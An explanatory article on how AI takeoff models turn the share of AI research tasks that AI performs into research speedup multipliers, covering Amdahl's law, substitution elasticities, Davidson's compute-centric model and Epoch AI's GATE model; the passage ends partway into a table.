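# Automated task shares and research speedup multipliers in AI takeoff models

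## What takeoff models mean by automation and by research speed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating AI research to far exceeding human abilities. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, and if better systems take over more of that work, their successors may arrive sooner. The idea of takeoff rests on this feedback loop, and takeoff models use assumptions about it to forecast how many months or years a takeoff will last.

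Some takeoff models start from an automated task share, the fraction of a defined set of tasks that AI performs, or could perform, in place of people. Others start from a research speedup. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving uses a task share. Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a speedup in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario. For each of several milestones, they state directly how many times faster research goes once AI reaches it, then use that number to shorten the time that people working alone would need.

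Converting the share of research tasks that AI automates into a research speedup requires assumptions about how those tasks combine, which can't be inferred from either number. If AI does 90% of the work, research goes ten times faster only under some of these assumptions.

### The research loop and its inputs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of activity. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, watching the big ones for signs of failure. Then they analyze the results, which suggest new ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland group these activities into two, selecting experiments and implementing them. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because code is easier to check than a research decision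 and there is more code to learn from. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, makes much the same distinction between engineering and research, and reports that the company's Claude models remain much weaker than people at choosing goals.

This loop uses computing power ("compute") as well as people. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of a project's compute goes into one large training run, and teams share the rest. Each team does perhaps one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work are tested at larger scale and eventually used in the main run. The loop therefore has at least three distinct inputs: research labor, the experiment compute on which researchers test ideas, and the training compute that goes into the final model. Labor and experiment compute depend on each other, because researchers can't test ideas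 without chips and chips are of little use without a good experiment to run, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

Automation adds another use for a company's chips, because the AIs doing the research also run on them. The company can use a given processor to run an experiment, train the next model, or run another copy of the AI that is designing the experiment.

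The results of research and the growth of training compute meet in a quantity called effective compute: training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles the compute in its training run, and meanwhile finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Many takeoff models track this product, because it puts better ideas and more chips on one scale. (The phrase has a second use. In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it means the amount of research work that AI can supply from a fixed stock of chips. That quantity appears below as AI labor.)

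### What a multiplier multiplies

A claim that AI makes research "2x faster" can refer to any of three quantities.

The first is labor uplift, which measures AI's help in units of human effort. Ryan Greenblatt defines it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a staff survey about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. He imagines a company that can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have all its staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Serial labor uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent. Parallel labor uplift is defined the same way, except that instead of faster staff, the company gets X times as many people of similar skill and knowledge, working at normal speed.

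Greenblatt considers a parallel uplift much less useful than a serial uplift of the same size. One reason, which Tadepalli models in *Efficiency vs Capability*, is that parallel efforts duplicate one another, so doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If a team's output grew with the square root of its headcount, it would need four times as many people to match what it could produce at double speed. Someone who reports "10x" while picturing many AI assistants working in parallel may therefore be describing a fairly modest serial uplift. Below, "labor uplift" means serial uplift unless otherwise specified.

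The software progress multiplier measures how many times faster algorithms and training methods improve with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the AI R&D progress multiplier. They define it as the number of weeks a project without any AI from after 2024 would need to match one week of progress by a project with such AI, if neither could scale up its compute significantly.

The overall capability multiplier takes in everything that makes models better, growth in training compute included.

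A 2x multiplier means different things for labor, software progress and overall progress. With a labor uplift of 2x, staff get as much done as they would at double speed, but they have no more chips to run experiments on. By Greenblatt's reasoning, software research would go twice as fast if experiment compute also doubled, but the gain from labor alone is smaller. A software progress multiplier of 2x means that algorithms improve as much in six months as they otherwise would in a year. New data centers don't open any sooner, so progress from bigger training runs continues at its old pace and total capability growth less than doubles. An overall multiplier of 2x is therefore the strongest of these claims. Unless compute growth also speeds up, it requires a software multiplier above 2x, which in turn requires an even higher labor uplift.

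Confusing labor uplift with overall progress has produced at least one apparent contradiction. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organization METR, estimated that AI was probably more than doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers. A few months earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was falling well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Both can be true, as Kwa points out, because he was estimating labor uplift and Anthropic was describing overall progress.

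A multiplier also depends on its baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare research with AI to imagined research without it at the same moment, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares a company with its own past. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This multiplier includes capability growth from all causes, so METR had to estimate AI's share of the acceleration separately, and tentatively put it at about 80%.

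The two kinds of baseline can give very different results. If the easy discoveries are made first, a research team needs more effort each year just to keep up its rate of progress. AI might then double the pace relative to a world without AI while progress per year stays constant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that a rising share of automated tasks may simply be the next step needed to maintain the current pace, rather than a sign of an imminent takeoff. The share can therefore rise whether the field is accelerating, steady or even slowing.

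### Why a task share is not a speedup

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 hours, 50 of them spent coding. If an AI system does the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 hours and everything else still takes 50. The project then takes 55 hours instead of 100, so automating half the work makes it about 1.8 times faster.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If f is the fraction of the original time that goes to the tasks AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become, then

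speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large s is. This ceiling is 2x when f is 50% and 10x when f is 90%. Having AI do 90% of the work therefore makes research about ten times faster only if the AI finishes its share in almost no time. If the AI is ten times faster than people, the speedup is 5.3x. If it is only as fast as the people it replaces, and they wait for it to finish, there is no speedup.

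When AI automates nearly all research tasks, the remaining tasks limit the overall speedup. A contributor to the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* estimates that activities where AI helps little make up at least 1% of the AI research workload, which caps the acceleration at 100x. Increasing the automated share from 99% to 99.9% would raise that cap to 1,000x, though the change would be barely visible on a chart of task shares. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same logic to lower levels of automation. They suppose that AI speeds up coding about 100-fold and conclude that research as a whole speeds up far less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and discuss what to try next.

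The weak point of Amdahl's law is its assumption that every research project needs the same tasks in the same proportions before and after automation. The contributor just mentioned concedes that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could make up for slowness elsewhere, because it would need fewer experiments. A more ordinary exception is that people adapt when code becomes easier to produce. Researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, and those who used to write it can do other work.

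A second formula allows for this. Let f now be the share of research tasks that AI can perform, weighted by the labor they require. Let L be the number of human researchers, and A the amount of AI labor, counted in researcher-equivalents. AI spreads its labor over the tasks it can do, so each gets an intensity of A/f. The people move to the remaining tasks, where the intensity rises to L/(1 − f). If the two groups of tasks combine in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, total research labor is

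R = (A/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

With 100 researchers and no AI, R is 100. If an AI can do half the tasks and supplies labor worth 100 researchers, each half of the work gets twice the labor it had before, so R is 200, a speedup of 2x. If the AI labor is worth 1,000 researchers, R is about 630, a speedup of 6.3x, even though the automated share is still 50%.

If the company can run only 10 researchers' worth of AI, the formula gives a figure below 100, which would mean that automation had reduced total research labor. In practice, people would go back to some of the tasks AI can do, because there is too little AI labor to cover them all. Tadepalli calculates that this begins when f exceeds A/(A + L). Beyond that point, total research labor is simply A + L, here 110, and a higher task share adds nothing until there is more AI labor. The same 50% share can therefore mean a speedup of 1.1x,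 2x or 6.3x, depending on the amount of AI labor, which the share doesn't measure.

### Complements and substitutes

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough AI labor can speed up a half-automated research process without limit, whereas Amdahl's law puts a hard ceiling on the speedup. The formulas differ in how far more work on one kind of task can make up for too little on another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa gives two examples. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so doubling one is nearly as good as doubling both. Left and right shoes are complements, so doubling only the left shoes barely helps.

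A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers the whole range. Tadepalli's version, slightly rearranged, is

R = [f × (A/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is an average of the labor going into each task, and σ determines the type of average. When σ is very large, it is the ordinary average, and R approaches A + L because an hour of AI work is as good as an hour of human work on any task. At σ = 1, it is the geometric average, which is the Cobb-Douglas formula above. As σ falls toward zero, R approaches the smaller of A/f and L/(1 − f), so the scarcer input limits research. The most R can then reach is L/(1 − f), which is 200 for 100 researchers and a half-automated process, the same 2x that Amdahl's law gives for an infinitely fast machine.

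The speedups below come from applying this function to a team of 100 people, with people returning to automated tasks wherever there is too little AI labor.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor, in researchers | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.1x | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 100 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2x | 3.6x | 6.3x |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2x | 4x | 20x |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10x | 11x | 11x |
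| 90% | 10,000 | 10x | 55x | 87x |

The elasticity has little effect while AI labor is scarce but a very large effect once AI labor is abundant, which is the situation takeoff models mostly cover.

Kwa's variant describes one researcher dividing a working day between coding and everything else. Suppose coding took half the day before AI, and AI makes it ten times faster. The uplift is 1.8x at σ = 0, where the formula reduces exactly to Amdahl's law, 3.2x at σ = 1, and 5.5x at σ = 2. The researcheriable spends the time saved on the new bottleneck if the two kinds of work are complements, but spends more time coding than before if they are substitutes, because an hour of coding then adds the most output.

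Nobody knows the right σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, borrowed from a model of the wider economy, and allows a range of 0 to 0.83. For any σ below 1, unlimited AI labor can speed up research by a factor of at most (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If half the tasks are automated, this maximum is 2x at σ = 0, about 6x at 0.61 and about 59x at 0.83. So even when the task share is known exactly, uncertainty about σ can change the maximum speedup by a factor of about thirty.

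The σ above is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. A separate elasticity, between research labor and experiment compute, determines how much a labor uplift speeds up software progress. Greenblatt thinks the relationship between labor and compute is close to Cobb-Douglas for moderate changes, while the published estimates Tadepalli cites range from strict complements to substitutes. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

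Tadepalli begins with tasks because the usual alternative adds up all research labor, human and artificial, into a single stock. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and I think most people who have supervised first-year students would agree. A task share at least allows for work that no quantity of weaker labor can do. Tadepalli admits that he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, but he considers the assumption easier to accept there.

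### What AI could do, what people use it for, what it does unaided

The formulas need a value for f, and published shares measure at least three different things.

Some automation shares describe what AI could do. Davidson's 20% and 100%, for example, refer to tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. Capability tests provide evidence for such shares, but Chan and colleagues caution that it is unclear how directly test results translate into productivity, because AI can be hard to fit into real work. They also note that existing tests mainly cover software engineering and largely miss steps such as generating and prioritizing ideas.

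Other figures describe what people use AI for. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers directed and reviewed that work, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the engineering was done without them.

The strictest definition of automation counts only what AI does unaided. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, offers a way to separate this from mere use in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its staff listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Code that Claude writes and an engineer reviews seems to belong at 3 or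 4. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which the group acknowledges are quite subjective.

The choice of reading changes the result even in a simple calculation. Suppose AI instantly writes all the code in the 100-hour project, but a person needs 15 hours to review it. Measured by use, AI's share is all 50 hours of coding. The person still works 65 hours, so the speedup is about 1.5x rather than 2x. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude's output grew, and that the company called it a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

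The automated share also depends on how tasks are weighted. A share can count tasks equally or weight them by lines of code, wages or hours, but Amdahl's law works only with hours measured before AI arrived. In the first example above, coding took 50% of the project's hours before AI and 9% afterward (5 hours of 55). Someone who used a survey of how researchers spend their time today in the formula would therefore underestimate how much of the work coding used to be.

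The list of tasks also changes. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company would probably have left most of it undone. The saving is four years if measured by how long the work would take by hand, but it may be far less if measured by what the company would have paid to have the errors fixed. A reader commenting at Redwood Research objects that task shares ignore how AI changes which work a company does. The same reader finds labor uplift better but still imperfect, because even very fast people without AI would write less code than normal people with it, and would spend their extra speed on other things.

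## Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model: takeoff from the share of tasks AI can do

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) bases its forecast on the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson expected this share to be hard to measure, but he wanted a quantity that described what all AI systems could do together, and economists who study automation already had equations linking the share of tasks that machines perform to total output. He adapted those equations into the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates both the world economy and AI research. Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where readers can enter their own values and rerun the forecast. It describes the website in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

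### What the 20% and the 100% count

Davidson's share covers cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. Even a plumber has many of them, such as working out what is wrong from the sight and sound of a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay for time spent on that task / total pay for all tasks

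A task that takes up 1% of the world's paid hours, at twice the average wage, therefore has a weight of 2%.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their routines to use it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, automating email requires enough chips for AI to write that many.

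Davidson measures takeoff from when this share reaches 20% to when it reaches 100%. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Workers earn about half of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion a year, so 20% corresponds to about $10 trillion of work a year.

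### From training compute to a task share

The first step of the simulation is to calculate the effective compute in the world's largest training run. Davidson counts computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

He measures software efficiency relative to the algorithms of 2020. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, effective compute grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously, so it triples every year.

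In the product, a better algorithm is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. A reviewer disputes this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, gained more from extra computation than the older networks they replaced. The reviewer calculates that if this pattern continued from training runs of 10^24 FLOP to 10^36, transformers would be about 150 times more valuable than a fixed factor implies.

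Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform all of them would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether it is one system or many. He based the figure on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates training requirements by analogy with brains and evolution, and multiplied by ten because AGI is a higher bar than Cotra's. For AI that can perform 20% of tasks, he guesses 10^32 FLOP. The ratio between the two requirements is the effective FLOP gap. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, but he considers anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible.

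The evidence for this ratio is indirect. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Having used both, Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap about 100,000. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller estimate. Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", estimates that a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger AI model might need 100 times the training computation, so the gap might be about 100. The gap could also be small because AI that does only part of a job can be awkward to use. An AI that can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format may be of little use until it can write the plan too, so the whole job would become automatable at about the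 same time as its parts.

The reviewer objects that much of this is the wrong kind of evidence. The gap should run from the paid task that AI finds easiest to the one it finds hardest, but Davidson also considers the step from amateur to champion at Go, which is a single game. Brain size and IQ put all abilities on one scale, although AI can be far better than people at one thing and useless at another. The reviewer argues that such comparisons give lower bounds at best, and that Davidson should take the largest instead of averaging them. The objection is strong, and Davidson grants part of it. His long *Takeoff speeds report* notes that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, although calculators can multiply them. A larger gap would mean a slower takeoff than he predicts.

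Davidson guesses the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, but the simulation also needs requirements for all other shares. The code divides the AGI requirement by a fixed power of u, where u is the seventh root of the gap: u^4 for 50% of tasks, u^7 for 20%, u^8.5 for 10%, u^9.5 for 5% and u^10.5 for 0%. It then connects these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The best-guess values give the following requirements.

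| Cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute required, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10^30 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

Davidson calls the method "pretty hacky". He sets the requirements slightly lower for tasks in hardware and software research than for the economy as a whole because, he reasons, AI research involves a lot of code and little physical work. When AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already be able to automate 40% of the research that improves AI.

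### From a task share to faster progress

Once AI can perform a task, the simulation checks whether there is enough compute to replace the people doing it, and there usually is. Using his best-guess requirements, Davidson calculates that by the time anyone trains AGI, the world could run about ten trillion copies of it.

AI labor and human labor then combine. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simple version for software research:

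I = L^(1−f) × C^f

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, without its constant. L is still the number of human researchers, and f is still the automated share. I is the total research input, and C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers.

Hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, which AI labor can't replace, so Davidson adds capital, K:

I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

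Davidson sets α, the weight on capital, at 0.3. World output follows the same equation with α at 0.5. In each case, K, L and C are the amounts devoted to that activity. In the full model, software research also has a fixed part, the physical compute used for experiments.

In the software equation, AI adds f times the growth rate of C to the growth rate of research input. If C grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points, about as much as Davidson expects from hiring during an investment boom. Below that share, human investment drives most of the acceleration.

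The actual simulation uses CES functions, in which the tasks left to people hold back progress more. Davidson sets the substitution parameter ρ at −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.67. Automating a share f then multiplies research input by at least 1/(1−f) and, by the CES ceiling given earlier, at most

1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up research by 1.25x to about 2x, automating half by 2x to 8x, and automating 75% by 4x to 64x. Capital and experiment compute limit the speedup further. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

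There is little evidence to settle how tight the compute limit on software research is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research compute and labor replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version the two are substitutes. In a version that takes account of the growing size of state-of-the-art models, they are complements. (This is the elasticity between labor and compute, not the one that ρ sets.)

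More research input means faster progress, with diminishing returns. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He initially estimated 2.5 from data on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, then halved it because researchers get unusually quick feedback on ImageNet and would probably make slower progress on something nobody has built. For hardware, each doubling of cumulative research produces about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys.

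Investment also grows faster once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential. From then on, spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 4%, human labor in software research grows at 25% instead of 20%, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it hits a cap. AI also raises world output, which leaves more money for chips. Davidson assumes these growth rates rather than deriving them from what investors would gain. He also leaves out the adjustment costs on new chips and other capital that Epoch AI later included in its own model, *GATE* (2025).

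Better hardware, better software and higher spending increase the effective compute in the next training run, which lets AI perform more tasks. They also increase the number of AI workers on each task already automated. The simulation then repeats the calculation. A research multiplier is therefore an output of the model. Davidson can calculate, for example, how long AI takes to go from doubling humanity's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. He measures that output by the number of remote human workers needed to match it, so the multiplier is a parallel uplift.

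### The predicted takeoff

With best-guess values, takeoff lasts about five years. If companies kept building better AI but nobody used it to automate tasks, the same progress would take about 12 years. So automation speeds up progress by an average of about 2.5 times over the whole takeoff, though the speedup is much larger near the end.

Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. (The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.) The median takeoff is shorter than the one in the best-guess run for two reasons. Davidson discarded draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allowed for the possibility that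 research is much easier to automate than other work, in which case AI research has already sped up a lot by the time takeoff begins.

The median time from 20% to 100% automation of hardware and software research tasks is 4.3 years. The period is this long because it starts before AI has done much to speed up its own development. "Davidson's three years" is therefore the wrong figure to quote for the time from 20% to 100% automation of AI research.

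Davidson's own estimate, which adjusts for factors the simulation omits, has a median of three years and a wider spread than the simulation's. He puts about 40% on a takeoff of more than five years and slightly over 20% on one of less than a year. The chance of a sudden jump in capabilities accounts for some of that 20%, but even assuming continuous progress he puts about 15% on less than a year. He expects AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything within a year of AGI, mainly because so much AI labor would be available for software research.

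### Changing the gap and the substitution parameter

The website's default settings, which let a model make up for a smaller training run by running longer on each task, give a takeoff of about 3.5 years, somewhat faster than the five-year run. Takeoff length also depends on the gap between the requirement for 20% of tasks and the requirement for AGI. If the first stays at 10^32 and the gap nearly vanishes, because an algorithmic trick takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, takeoff lasts about nine months. If the gap instead grows from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of ten million, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years.

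A stripped-down calculation shows how the gap interacts with ρ. Assume that people alone need three years to raise effective compute tenfold, which matches the 12 years above. Spread the tasks evenly across the gap and give AI unlimited labor, so that the maximum speedup applies throughout. If the gap is G factors of ten and k stands for the exponent 1 − 1/ρ, takeoff lasts

3G × 0.8^k / (k + 1) years.

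The fraction is the average of (1−f)^k as f rises from 0.2 to 1.

| Effective FLOP gap | ρ very negative (elasticity near 0) | ρ = −1.25 (elasticity 0.44) | ρ = −0.5 (elasticity 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 10,000x | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000,000x | 7.2 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Moving ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 nearly doubles the length of takeoff, about as much as widening the gap from 10,000 to ten million. But the table exaggerates the effect of ρ. For a gap of 10,000 and ρ at −0.5, the full model gives about five years instead of 1.5, because AI labor is limited, discoveries get harder, and spending on chips can't accelerate as quickly as research. When Davidson varied each input between a conservative and an aggressive value, the AGI training requirement mattered most, the gap came second, and the parameter for bottlenecks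 between research tasks came sixth.

The training requirement matters so much partly because it limits the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than today's largest training run, that gap can't be more than a factor of a thousand. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

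### Harder tasks, earlier investment

Widening the gap can also bring AGI forward. If the AGI requirement stays at 10^36, a wider gap means AI needs less compute to do 20% of tasks, so it starts speeding up research sooner. Conversely, when Davidson narrows the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years and changes nothing else, AGI arrives about three years later. The reasoning is sound, but the reviewer found it counterintuitive and asked Davidson to flag it wherever it came up.

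A second result is harder to defend. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than they thought, but keeps their estimate for the easiest 20%. They would raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7. With these changes, the world in the model wakes up to AI about 2.5 years earlier.

The cause is the formula that fills in the missing shares. The requirement for 5% of tasks is the requirement for 20% divided by u^2.5, and u grows with the gap. In this example, a higher requirement for the hardest tasks lowers the 5% requirement from 3.7 × 10^30 to 3.2 × 10^29, more than a factor of ten. The wake-up can come sooner even if the 20% requirement rises. This happens when the AGI requirement goes from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 100 to 100,000, which makes the 20% requirement about three times higher.

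Tying the requirements below 20% to the 20% mark alone removes this behavior. In the example with a gap of ten million, takeoff then lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above 20%, we should expect them to lie closer together below it too. That is a reasonable default without other information, but a poor rule after learning something specifically about the hard tasks. The assumption also fits badly with Davidson's expectation that the stretch from about 1% to 20% is at least roughly as long as the one from 20% to 100%. With his best-guess values, the code makes the lower stretch less than half as long, measured in factors of ten.

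The first result, that slower takeoff means earlier AGI, holds in the model when only the gap changes, but whatever slows takeoff in reality may change other things too. If companies find AI hard to fit into their work, for example, the gap may be wider, the remaining human tasks may hold research back more, and extra thinking time may take too much compute to make up for a smaller training run. With a gap of ten million, ρ at −1.25 and no trade between thinking time and training, the model gives both a slower takeoff and a later AGI. The first result is therefore a poor guide to when AGI would arrive if automation started slowly.

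### What the task share hides

In Davidson's model, either people do a task or AI does it. He avoids partial automation by defining tasks as the smallest pieces of work, so an AI that does half of a job is doing some of its tasks in full. But AI can also speed up a piece of work that a person still controls from start to finish. Suppose a new tool lets researchers do everything twice as fast but completes nothing by itself. Their labor uplift is 2x, but the automated share is zero, so research in the model goes no faster. A model based on this share will therefore tend to miss acceleration in the years when AI works mostly as an assistant.

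The model also uses a fixed list of tasks. Davidson suggests treating new kinds of work as new uses of old tasks that AI can't yet do. His equations partly allow for this, because the remaining human tasks become more important as automation advances. But the AGI requirement then has to cover work that doesn't exist yet, and the amount of that work depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to predict.

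Weighting tasks by 2020 pay could also affect the result. People spend less on a task once it becomes cheap, as the reviewer points out for machine translation, so with weights from 2000 or 2010, the tasks already automated would make up a larger share of the total. The reviewer suggested rerunning the model with such weights to see whether its predictions change.

Other omissions affect the timing. Davidson assumes that people move immediately to the remaining tasks when AI takes over theirs, and that organizations use new AI without delay. Both assumptions make progress too fast, though he thinks the delays would be shorter in AI research than in most of the economy. He also leaves out training data, which could slow takeoff if it is hard to collect. The reviewer thought progress could instead be faster than the model predicts, because a few new tricks might bring AGI within years. The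 reviewer's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Such an advance lets a model do something new, and the reviewer doubted that a measure of algorithmic efficiency could capture it.

### The default run and what happened

Little of the model can be tested yet because it covers decades. In the default run, AI could readily automate 1% of cognitive tasks around 2029, 20% around 2036 and all of them by 2040. The 2029 date already looks too late. By Davidson's arithmetic, 1% of cognitive work is worth about $500 billion a year, which is what ten million people earn at $50,000 each. The world has more than 20 million programmers by common estimates, so at that wage AI would reach 1% if it could do half of their work. At Anthropic, Claude was already writing most of the code by May 2026. This doesn't prove that AI had passed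 1%, because few companies resemble Anthropic and people still oversaw the work.

The default curve is also hard to reconcile with earlier systems. The leading models of late 2024 were already doing useful programming work with roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, a thousand times less than the 10^30 at which AI begins to automate anything in the table above. Extra thinking time could make up some of the difference.

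Investment also sped up before AI reached the 6% mark. According to Epoch AI's data, by early 2025 the computation used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the default run. At 12-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take less than four years to cross, even with no further acceleration from AI, though spending can't keep growing so quickly for long.

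Entering these growth rates alone moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Also assuming that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks moves it to late 2028. That assumption shifts the date about as much as the growth rates do, but it rests on a judgment about what those systems could do, and 1% or 10% would have been about as easy to defend.

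## Epoch AI's GATE model: automation driven by investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) derives how much is spent on AI, whereas Davidson assumed how fast that spending would grow. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research and software research, aiming to give a typical household the best consumption over the long run. Investment in AI lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thinks it is better than earlier takeoff models at showing how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories.

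### From spending to effective compute

In the model, chips get much more expensive when the world buys them quickly, because the industry needs time to expand its factories and supply chains. With the default values, the average chip costs ten times its normal price if the world adds as many chips in a year as it already has, and a hundred times if it adds three times as many. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year.

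Hardware research improves only the chips bought afterward, while software research makes every existing chip more useful at once. Golub, an economist who also reviewed the paper, considers this difference very real in the industry. The growth rate of software efficiency, S, depends on annual spending on software research, I:

growth rate of S = θ × I^0.14 × S^(−0.32) × (1 − log S / log S_max)

S starts at 1 in 2025, and the constant θ makes it grow at 70% a year at first. The factor S^(−0.32) slows progress as ideas get harder to find. The last factor falls to zero as S approaches its ceiling, S_max (10,000 by default).

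The planner splits the world's effective compute between training AI and running it.

### When AI takes over a task

Epoch AI arranges all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, by how much effective compute it takes to train AI to do them. The share that AI can do, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm (base 10) of effective training compute, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ

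Here f₀ is the share AI can already do, T is the effective compute at which it can do everything, and Δ is the number of factors of ten over which the share climbs from f₀ to 100%. Below that range, f stays at f₀. By default f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure Epoch AI takes from Cotra's report. Epoch AI's documentation sets Δ at 55% of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, or about 5.9. C also accounts for letting AI think longer, which can make up for a training run about 300 times too small.

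Epoch AI chose the 10% figure, which is not a count of tasks, partly because it makes the model's spending on computing match the small share of world output that has historically gone to chips.

| Tasks AI can do | Effective compute in GATE, in FLOP | Effective compute in Davidson's model, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
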